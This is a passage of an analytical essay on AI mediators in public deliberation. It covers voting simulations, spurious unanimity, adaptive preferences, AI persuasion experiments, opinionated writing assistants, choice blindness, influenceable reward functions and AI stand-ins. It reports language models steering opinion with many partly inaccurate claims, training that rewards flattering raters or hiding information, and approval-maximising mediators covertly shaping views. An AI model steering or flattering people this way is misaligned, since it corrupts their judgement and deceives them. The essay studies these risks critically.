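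The researchers scored each result on a combination of total satisfaction and the share of voters who approved of at least one winner. Simple approval voting, which elects the five candidates with the most approvals, scored 0.838 without deliberation. Its score rose to 0.953 after one round of deliberation in groups that mixed majority and minority voters in proportion, and to 0.984 after five rounds in changing groups. Deliberation in groups from only one side raised it only to 0.88. Two more complicated rules that guarantee proportional representation scored about 0.92 without deliberation.

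The minority's own candidates did less well than these scores suggest. The minority made up a fifth of the voters, so its proportional share was one of the five seats. Without deliberation, approval voting never elected a candidate whom the minority had favoured more than the majority did. It elected an average of 0.48 such candidates after one round of deliberation in mixed groups, and about 0.65 after five rounds in changing groups.

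The simulation supports mixing groups, but it can't show that real deliberation works as well. Its voters exchange no reasons, and their agreement grows because the model only ever moves them towards one another. Mehra and colleagues also didn't test whether deliberation prevents majority cycles.

Approval ballots avoid cycles in the final count because each option gets a total. If each of the nine residents approves her top two drafts, keeping 18 gets seven approvals, 16 for local elections gets six, and 16 for all elections gets five. If the model never writes the draft that keeps 18, and everyone's other approvals stay the same, 16 for local elections wins by six to five. But people often judge an option by what else is on offer. If each resident instead approves only whichever of the two remaining drafts she prefers, 16 for all elections wins by five to four, and seven of the nine would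 again rather have kept 18.

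## Can everyone agree and the result still be wrong?

Even when people agree sincerely and after careful thought, their agreement can be poor evidence that the result is good. Agreement does make the choice simpler. If every resident prefers the same draft, there is no cycle to break and no minority to override. The Pareto principle, which requires respecting unanimous preferences, is one of Arrow's conditions for a voting rule, and few people object to it.

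### Agreement from contradictory beliefs

Suppose the council offers to link a tenant's fixed rent to market rents, which would cost her and her landlord £200 each. If market rents rise, he gains £1,000 and she loses £1,000. Otherwise, the reverse happens. He thinks a rise is 80% likely, so he expects to gain 0.8 × £1,000 − 0.2 × £1,000 − £200 = £400. She thinks a rise is only 20% likely, so she also expects to gain £400. Both vote for the scheme.

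Yet together they are certain to lose 4, because one pays whatever the other wins and both pay the fee. If they shared a single estimate, their expected gains would look like this:

| Chance that rents rise | Landlord | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −8 | 4 |
| 40% | −4 | 0 |
| 50% | −2 | −2 |
| 60% | 0 | −4 |
| 80% | 4 | −8 |

The landlord gains only if the chance is above 60%, and the tenant only if it is below 40%. If they shared the same estimate, whatever it was, at least one of them would withdraw.

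Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement like this "spurious unanimity". In his main example, a poor country considers a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and would welcome that. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but they disagree about what it will do and about what would be good. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their unanimity as a reason to fund it. He assumes that the citizens are ideally reflective, so the problem does not come from careless thinking. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe the objection as fairly well accepted.

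The statement on the voting age could easily have this fault. One resident might approve of letting 16-year-olds vote in local elections because she expects it to lead to them voting in all elections, and another because he expects it to end the campaign for that.

People often agree for different reasons, though, and Sunstein sees these incompletely theorised agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people to show one another respect. This is a good defence when all the reasons can be sound at once, as when one resident cares about young taxpayers and another about forming the habit of voting. It doesn't work for the landlord and the tenant, whose estimates can't both be right. Mongin also separates a people's right to act on its unanimous decisions from the question of whether its shared preference gives an observer a reason to agree.

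Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test to tell these cases apart. Everyone must prefer the proposal, and there must be some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. In one of their examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making $10 million, while an investor puts the chance at 30%. He risks the $1 million she needs in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared any estimate above about 17%, so it passes, whereas the rent scheme fails. But the shared belief doesn't have to be true, so the deal would pass even if the real chance of success were 5% and the investor were making a mistake.

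Mongin goes further. In another version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and help the poor. One group wants the first effect and regrets the second, the other feels the opposite, and each thinks the good outweighs the bad. Mongin denies that even this agreement settles whether to build the bridge. I find this too strict, since neither group would be surprised by what the bridge did, and an official who followed this rule would have to distrust most political compromises. Gilboa and colleagues accept agreement when the outcomes are certain, because in their view tastes can't be wrong in the way beliefs can.

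People can also agree because each has only part of the evidence. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who draws a white ball assumes the other person probably drew a black one, so gives "odd" a 90% chance. If both draw white, both say "odd" and both are wrong. If they heard each other's answers, each could work out what the other had drawn and correct the mistake.

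Something similar could happen with the lessons on government. One resident knows that the grant for them has ended and assumes the council will pay from its reserves. Another knows that the reserves are empty and assumes there is still a grant. Both approve the statement, although their combined knowledge shows that there is no money. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another, so they would have discovered a problem like this only if the AI mediator had told them both facts. A mediator could ask everyone what they expect the proposal to do, show the group where the answers conflict, and then ask for approval again.

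### Agreement through vague wording

A mediator could also get the landlord and the tenant to agree by writing "rents in our town should be fair". Both would probably sign it without changing their minds about anything.

It is not hard to write a text that both sides of a dispute like. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants rated AI responses on 20 disputed political issues. On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 for approval with both sides, and on school vouchers and hate speech the best responses reached 0.70. Responses written from one side's perspective scored about 0.75 with that side and less than 0.5 with the other. These were a chatbot's answers rather than group statements, and someone can approve of an answer as fair without committing to any policy, so the high scores on school vouchers don't show that the two sides agree about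 vouchers.

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) measured approval and quality separately in a trial of Agora, a teaching tool in which users draft a policy and a language model predicts how far each of 90 real interviewees would support it. In the trial, 44 students wrote proposals on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic workers before foreign ones, and those whose proposals won the most support received a bonus. Because a vague proposal can win support, the researchers also scored whether each one was specific enough to act on, gave reasons and acknowledged other perspectives. Students who could hear the interviewees explain their views acknowledged other perspectives better than students who saw only the predicted support.

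The model's predictions matched the interviewees' earlier votes on the two issues 82% of the time. But those were votes on definite proposals, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, so the figure doesn't show whether the model can predict how people would react to a vague rewording. And since students wrote the statements, the trial provides little evidence of how often AI mediators write vague ones.

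The evidence from small groups is fairly reassuring because the Habermas Machine's AI-written statements were more than platitudes. But a statement can be informative about the arguments and still leave open what the council should do.

To avoid vague statements, Boehmer and colleagues told their model to write an opinion with "a single, clear stance" and a very high level of detail, and not to list several viewpoints. They also set a minimum length to keep meaningless statements off the slate. Being specific is easier in a slate, where each statement represents people who broadly agree. In a divided group, every extra detail gives somebody a new reason to object, so a mediator that aims for approval has an incentive to leave details out.

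Outsiders could test a group statement by reading it with a list of specific measures, such as letting 16-year-olds vote in local elections without funding lessons, and saying which ones it supports. If they can't agree, or if the statement seems to support every measure, it is too vague to guide an official. The people who signed it should answer the same question, because they may have discussed details that outsiders don't know.

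Vague agreements can still be useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" is crucial to making constitutions. People who disagree about libel or obscenity can agree to protect free speech and let courts work out the details. This works if they accept who or what fills in the details. In Collective Constitutional AI, that was the trained model.

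### Preferences adapted to deprivation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster calls preferences like the fox's in the fable "adaptive". People stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want less.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that deprivation can also affect how people judge their own condition. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. The survey asked about health rather than preferences, and some widows may have been unwilling to complain to a stranger. But an AI mediator that faithfully summarised their answers would have reported that widows had very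 few complaints about their health.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, did not protest about their living conditions until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, including health and political participation, whether or not people ask for them. People remain free not to use these capabilities, as when someone who has enough food chooses to fast.

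Critics call this paternalistic. If officials discount a poor woman's preferences because she is poor, she has less say than a rich woman, whose circumstances also shaped what she wants. Outsiders can also misread a poor woman's choices. A woman who lets her husband and sons eat first may know that she is hungry but think she would lose the support she depends on if she started a quarrel. She doesn't need anyone to correct her values, and an income of her own might help her much more.

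Serene Khader takes this criticism seriously in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She limits the concern to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably change under better conditions and after examining them. When a preference is suspected of fitting this description, she recommends talking with the people who hold it, since they may have good reasons that outsiders missed. This seems to me the best answer to the charge of paternalism, because officials can doubt that a preference shows what is good for someone without claiming the right to override it.

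The 16-year-old who lost interest in voting because nobody would let her vote is a milder case. The town could let people her age vote in one local election and then ask them again. If they were now keen to vote, their earlier indifference would look like weak evidence. But people also adapt to what they have, so their new enthusiasm would not be conclusive. Asking them what they had failed to see before would help, as long as the questions, whether from a person or an AI system, didn't suggest the answers.

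### Wishes about how other people should live

People also have preferences about one another's lives. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that these can bring the Pareto principle into conflict with personal freedom. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
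|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

In Sen's example, Prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, but he would most like Prude to read it because he thinks it would do Prude good. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. A rule that follows both this shared preference and each man's choice about his own reading ranks the options in a circle: Prude reading beats Lewd reading, Lewd reading beats nobody reading, and nobody reading beats Prude reading. Sen proved that any rule that allows every combination of preferences, always follows unanimous preferences, and lets at least two people each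 decide a matter of their own will sometimes leave no best option.

Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights, so if both men really prefer that Prude be the one to read the book, they can make a deal. That is a fair point, but the deal binds them because they made it. An official who merely learns that their preferences match has no right to order Prude to read the book. An AI mediator that wrote "we agree that Prude should read the book" would hide that Prude would rather not read it.

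In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argues that ethics should consider what people would want if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned with great care. He would still exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He says we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

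Harsanyi's filter would not exclude Prude's preference, because Prude means well. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more broadly to counting "external" preferences, which concern what other people should have or do. But most residents who deliberate on the voting age are over 18, so nearly everything they want from the deliberation concerns other people, and a strict filter on external preferences would exclude it.

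In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin argues that there can be good reasons to ignore some preferences, even within a theory built on satisfying them. People may wish they didn't have certain desires, and in public life they often keep the uglier ones to themselves. The danger is that they change how they justify an aim without giving it up. A resident who wants fewer poor teenagers to vote might say that she worries about "pressure from parents". An AI mediator that is good at turning harsh opinions into agreeable prose could write that justification for her, and the rest of the group would not see the aim they were approving.

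The stakes are much higher for a powerful AI that acts on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an online essay, describes a case where 51% of people agree about everything and would, other things being equal, slightly prefer that the other 49% suffer. An AI that always picks the option that beats every other in a majority vote would hurt the 49% as much as it could, however little the majority cared. In ordinary politics the minority would resist, and the majority wouldn't fight a civil war over a mild wish, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that restraint.

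Letting people bargain can give more power to those who want to do more harm. In a later version of coherent extrapolated volition, delegates negotiate for each person and assume that a lottery will settle the vote if they fail to agree. Suppose one delegate in 1,000 wants to hurt everybody else. If his plan would take 1,000 units of wellbeing from each of them, they each expect to lose 1 unit in the lottery. If it would take a million units, they each expect to lose 1,000, and will concede far more to make him drop it.

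Adding up everyone's scores is no safer. Suppose the AI rescales each person's scores to have a variance of 1. Someone who thinks half the options are good and half are bad then has a gap of 2 between a good option and a bad one. A fanatic who values only one option in a trillion has a gap of about a million between that option and the rest, enough to outweigh nearly half a million people like the first.

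Yudkowsky's original proposal has two possible answers. Reflection might weaken hatred, and a minority's strong objection could cancel a majority's weak wish. If either is true, the 49% may be safe. But nobody can check the first, which is a prediction about people's extrapolated wishes, and the second depends on the AI's designers choosing a rule that gives strong objections that much weight.

### People who are affected but absent

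Participants can also all agree on a policy that harms other people. Tessler and colleagues point out that a real policy may affect far more people than took part in the deliberation, and that organisers should consider the harm to those left out. Larger deliberations would include more of the people affected. The town could include 12-year-olds, who will soon live under whatever voting age it supports, but it can't include people who haven't been born.

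Suppose every resident of a town approves a proposal to fund civics lessons with a loan that the town will start to repay in 2060. They might share accurate beliefs, understand the proposal in the same way and wish nobody harm. Their agreement still shows only that the proposal suits current residents, most of whom will not have to repay the loan.

One response is to have somebody speak for the people who are missing. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to deliberate as if they were living in 2060. This can make people take long-term consequences seriously, but nobody from 2060 can correct their mistakes. An AI system that spoke for future residents would have the same problem, and might sound more certain than it should.

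Future people will almost certainly need clean water and a solvent council, whatever else they value, and the town can protect those interests without knowing their other views. A sceptic could fairly say that we know too little about those other views to give them any weight, and that is a good reason not to guess whether future people would favour a voting age of 16.

### What rights and filters could do

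Organisers can filter preferences before they count them, or they can rule out certain results afterwards. Filtering out malice requires judging people's motives. An AI system would have to infer those motives from a paragraph or two, and people would quickly learn to hide them. It is easier to check whether a result violates a right. A rule that no group may take away another resident's vote applies whether the group acted from spite or from sincere concern.

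Rights would not solve every problem here. The landlord and the tenant violate nobody's rights when they bet against each other, so they need better information instead. A right that protected everyone against every loss would also make action impossible. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* makes this point about an AI that may act only if nobody ends up worse off. With billions of people, anything the AI does will be worse for someone, and so will doing nothing. The essay suggests instead giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. For the town, this might mean that 16-year-olds could block a rule forcing them to reveal how they voted, but not every decision they disliked.

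Somebody also has to approve the rights. If a simple majority can reject them, they won't protect people when a majority wants to do harm. If a council or an AI company imposes them, the residents may never have accepted the limits on what they can decide. The town could ask residents to approve the rights before it picks any topics, when few residents know whether they will be in the minority. It could also require approval from each of the main groups, though a hostile group could then block the rights.

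The people a rule is meant to protect should have an especially strong say in it. A rule that kept 16-year-olds out of political meetings "for their own protection" would need their approval at least as much as their parents'. Any who have never been to such a meeting should have the chance to attend one before they answer. Future residents can't approve anything in advance, but the town can make it easy for them to repeal what it decides for them.

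## When does help with reflection become steering?

Rights can protect residents from one another, and asking the people affected can show which rights they accept. But if an AI system helped those people form their views, their approval may partly reflect the system's influence.

Suppose 50 of 100 residents would approve a statement that supports letting people vote in local elections at 16, combined with lessons in schools. An assistant then talks with each resident for ten minutes, and afterwards 70 approve. The additional 20 may have learned something that answered their doubts, or the assistant may have persuaded them by presenting only some of the evidence. The approval rate is 70% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which happened. Asking the residents whether the assistant was fair doesn't settle the question either, because the conversation may also have shaped their answers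 to that.

Human facilitators also influence the people they help, but each works with only a few small groups, while one AI model could talk with everyone in the country.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to win them over to a set position. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and the researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Giving the models personal details about the listener added less than half a point on average.

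The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information, which is also what an assistant should give people who want to reflect. It therefore matters which facts the assistant chooses and whether they are true. With the fact-based instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

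One method in this study resembles the Habermas Machine. At each turn, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one most likely to change the person's mind. With open models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and made the claims slightly less accurate. The Habermas Machine also has a second model, but it predicts approval rather than a change of mind. That difference would shrink if the Habermas Machine also talked with people before they voted, because changing their minds would then be one way to get their approval.

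In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Under these limits, the models did no better than debaters who had since received coaching.

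People in these conversations judged accuracy poorly. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up. Hearing false claims was also as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as hearing true ones was. This is a problem for deliberation projects, which often ask participants whether they learned something.

Much of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, 1.9 of the initial 12.9 points remained. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. A test of lasting endorsement would therefore detect a good deal of this influence if organisers waited long enough, but a council that acted within weeks would act before the views faded. Fading doesn't prove that the influence was improper, since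 most of the change after the deliberative poll in Dallas also faded.

These models were instructed to persuade, so the results show what an operator could do with such a system but don't tell us whether a neutral assistant steers people by accident. Neither the AI-guided reflection experiment nor the bias check on the Habermas Machine found a clear push in one direction.

An assistant can also steer people by agreeing with them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward a model for flattering the rater or hiding information. This is harder to detect than persuasion because nobody's answer changes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked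 more happy or more sad, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of trials when the system disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. People may think harder about the voting age than about faces, but if agreement ends reflection there too, a flattering assistant would leave residents with their first answers and the belief that they had examined them.

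### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Tessler and colleagues have suggested giving participants an assistant to help them put their views into words. Experiments on writing suggest that this could change the views themselves. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that tended to suggest text for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely to take the assistant's side in their posts as people who wrote without it. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a later survey.

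Language models have changed a great deal since then, but an overlapping team has found the same effect again. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also moved people more than ready-written arguments did.

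*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation. When people wrote with an opinionated assistant, they shifted from searching their memory for ideas to judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Suppose a resident would have written about the pressure her son was under at 16. She reads the suggestion "Young people have little experience of politics", thinks it sounds right, and never writes about her son. She has approved every word of her submission, and the mediator treats it as her opinion. An assistant that waited until she had finished a first draft would probably reduce this risk, because she would look for her own ideas before seeing any others.

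### Defending answers they never gave

People may also defend a view because they believe they already hold it. Choice blindness is the failure to notice a mismatch between what one chose and what one got. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other face. They missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

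Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 to 9, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the statements, so someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now seemed to have wanted to permit it. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversed answer, and they often gave coherent arguments for it. Even when people had chosen an extreme rating, they missed almost a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

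During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes.

Some of the resulting attitudes last, as Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found in two experiments reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In a related study, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, political preferences were still different about a week later, most clearly among people who had been free to explain the false answers at length. Giving reasons seems to have helped a mistake persist, which is troubling because deliberation relies on giving reasons to improve people's views.

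The effect has limits. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, and people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected only 12% of the false answers in one experiment but 41% in another. In the first, the researchers changed answers on paper, which hardly anyone would suspect. The second used a computer, and people know that computers malfunction. The researchers suggest that people work out their attitudes partly from what they seem to have answered.

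Residents who read an AI summary headed "Your view" should be more suspicious of it than people reading their own handwriting, because they know software wrote it. But the summary rewords everything, which could make a change of meaning harder to spot. Suppose an assistant misstates the views of ten residents in every 100, and half of those ten notice. If everyone else approves their summary, five of the 95 approved summaries will be wrong, or one in 19. The residents who missed the mistakes may then defend the misstated views in the discussion and come to hold them.

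*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. The system would trace a clause's origin by removing one person's contribution, rewriting the statement and comparing the two versions. The scheme is untested, and a right to object helps only people who notice the mistake. Organisers could make mistakes easier to notice by showing participants their own words beside the summary and asking them to mark any difference in meaning. They could also find out how often participants miss mistakes by reversing the meaning of a clause in a few summaries, provided that participants had agreed to such checks and saw the correction before the discussion.

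### Serving someone whose preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues describe the underlying problem mathematically. The standard model of an AI agent has one fixed reward function, which measures how good each action is. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can change.

In their example, an AI system repeatedly chooses whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at 100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. If a day without conspiracy theories counts as 0 for Bob in either state, five days look like this:

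| Policy | Rated by the original Bob | Rated by the influenced Bob | Rated each day by Bob as he is that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show them every day | −500 | 500 | 300 |

Let R(a, θ) be Bob's rating of action a when he is in state of mind θ. The second and third columns each add up R(aₜ, θ) over the days t, with θ fixed at one state. The last column adds up R(aₜ, θₜ), where θₜ is his state at the start of day t.

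The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to like them, while the influenced Bob wants it always to show them. No policy is best for both, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases "normatively ambiguous". A system that maximises the total of each day's own rating, as a compromise between the two, will convert him, because one day at −100 and four at 100 add up to 300.

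A mediator trained on approval at the end of a session has a similar problem, because only the person's final state of mind counts. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective as a "carte blanche" for influence. Counting only the original state of mind would hold a resident to her first answer, which defeats the purpose of deliberating. It can also backfire, as in an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The system encourages a man to fulfill his greatest ambition and become a poet, and he then dislikes the life he wanted.

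The paper compares eight objectives and finds that all of them either risk bad influence or are too cautious. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, so it doesn't aim to help her think better than she would have alone, and it can still lead to bad influence. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, she would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, this would require the system to do nothing.

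The same numbers can also describe a good influence. Suppose Bob can't stand reading about local government and rates the first article at −100, but then comes to enjoy the subject and is glad he started. The table would be the same, but most people would now want the system to show him the articles. Carroll and colleagues also observe that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. We therefore can't distinguish help from steering from ratings alone, and also need to know how the change came about.

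### Tests for legitimate influence

One proposed test is whether the person would accept the influence if someone told her about it. An assistant that hides half the evidence would fail, since few people would accept that. But her answer depends on when she is asked. After being influenced, Bob might be grateful to learn how the system had converted him, so his conversion would pass. If the person is asked before the conversation, the test can also rule out good influence. A resident who is sure that teenagers know nothing about politics might refuse to let an assistant show her evidence to the contrary, even though she would later be glad to have seen it.

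Another test requires the assistant to give opposing arguments equal strength. The test suits questions about values, such as how much it matters that some 16-year-olds pay tax, but it fails when the evidence is one-sided. If the schools have no money for the lessons, an assistant that made an equally strong case that they do would pass the test but mislead residents.

It is also hard to make the arguments on both sides equally strong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own prior beliefs, so the same instructions may not produce equally strong arguments. If organisers adjusted the arguments until both sides were equally persuasive, the side with worse evidence might get there just by making more claims, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the 2026 persuasion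 experiments.

Organisers could also check whether different systems lead people to similar views. This check would expose a slant in one model but miss one that all the models share. If every developer trains its models to please people, every assistant may favour the local compromise because it sounds reasonable. The check can also raise a false alarm. If only one of two assistants has the news that the grant for the lessons ended last week, its users may reach different views from the other group because they are better informed.

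The last proposal is that people should be able to undo the change. A resident who learns that the lessons have no funding can't unlearn it, yet this is the kind of influence an assistant should have. The persuasion in the 2026 experiments had mostly faded within ten months, so it would nearly pass this test. But if a referendum took place the day after the conversations, a shift of 12.9 points could easily decide the result.

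Because the tests are unreliable in different cases, a town could use several and treat each failed test as a reason to investigate. The first would be more useful if residents answered it twice, once before the conversation, after organisers explain what the assistant will do, and again afterwards, when they show each resident what it did. A system that improperly changed a resident's mind might win her later approval, but it could not have influenced her earlier answer. Someone who trusts AI systems too much might still accept bad influence both times.

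### Approval from people the system did not influence

These tests don't measure how much of the approval comes from the assistant's influence. To find out, the town could collect everyone's opinions, have the mediator write a statement from them, and only then randomly divide the residents into two groups. One group would reflect with the assistant and the other with human facilitators. Both would use the same briefing materials and then rate the statement.

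If 80% of the assistant's group and 78% of the second group approved, there would be little sign that the assistant had inflated approval. If only 55% of the second group approved, the assistant might have steered people or told them something useful. Organisers could then check the assistant's claims and have the facilitators discuss the accurate ones, along with any replies to them, with the second group. The facilitators should do this in conversation rather than in writing, because the 2025 study found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message from it. If approval in the second group then rose to about 80%, the information probably explained most of the gap. If it stayed near 55%, the town should not count the assistant's extra 25 points as considered support.

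## Can a prediction of people's considered views replace asking them?

Deliberation takes hours of many people's time, and so do the tests that show whether an AI assistant has steered them. If a model could predict what each resident would think after deliberating, the town could skip both. Proposals for doing this differ in how much they leave to the model. The most cautious one lets people correct what the model writes for them, and the most ambitious one involves no real participants.

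### Stand-ins that people can correct

An AI stand-in is a model that answers, votes or deliberates in place of a particular person. *Habermolt* describes a public website where stand-ins write group statements while their users are away. Each stand-in first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views to reuse on every topic. It checks the open deliberations at intervals she sets and joins any that its notes seem to cover. It then writes a short opinion in her name, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own.

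The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does, and recalculates it whenever a ranking changes. The user can edit or withdraw anything her stand-in wrote. A weekly email shows her the contribution that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

By May 2026 the site had 159 stand-ins and 2,404 opinions. Within a deliberation, opinions that stand-ins wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 without interviews and 0.649 with them, where identical texts would score 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to fill gaps in its notes with its own default view.

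Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 with a stand-in on the site had ever revised an opinion. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked, so an organiser can't count their silence as approval. An edit also doesn't show whether the user is fixing a mistake or has changed her mind. And it affects only what the stand-in writes later, so earlier opinions on similar topics stay as they were unless she finds and edits each one.

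People seem to prefer taking part to being represented by a stand-in. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending in their place an agent that had interviewed them, and being interviewed by a single model that then decided alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

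Participants also changed their policy views more when they took part in the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. People who delegate the discussion miss much of what might have changed their minds, so the agent may keep representing their first answers.

Even accurate stand-ins may not have equal influence. In 5,947 budget deliberations between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent moved the budget closer to its person's wishes if that person told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on certain models also had more influence. Two residents with the same opinion could therefore have unequal influence because one wrote better instructions.

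### Imitating a deliberation that never took place

Habermolt represents only people who sign up and give interviews. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted answers to far more questions than any group of people could discuss. A chatbot constantly meets questions about values, such as what to say about abortion, while a reasonably representative citizens' panel can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, suggested four steps:

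1. Collect questions about values that a chatbot has to answer.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them with help from an AI assistant, and record the discussions. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that background.
4. When a new question comes up, have copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, then aggregate their conclusions.

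He imagined a button beside each chatbot answer that a user could press to object to the answer. This would start a simulated panel discussion, which the user could read or join. If the panel disagreed with the chatbot, people could review the case. He did not want simulations to replace people in important decisions.

Leike listed several weaknesses in his own proposal. Simulating someone changing her mind during a discussion was technically hard in 2023. Nobody would be responsible for a bad decision, since no person would have made it. He also wanted the simulated participants to become better informed over time, but education tends to change people's values, so a wiser imitation might no longer represent the views of the person it imitates. Rosati raised the same difficulty about ideal advisers.

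He presented the plan as a practical step towards coherent extrapolated volition. But he would have updated the model with recordings of new human deliberations, so its values would change only as fast as people's did.

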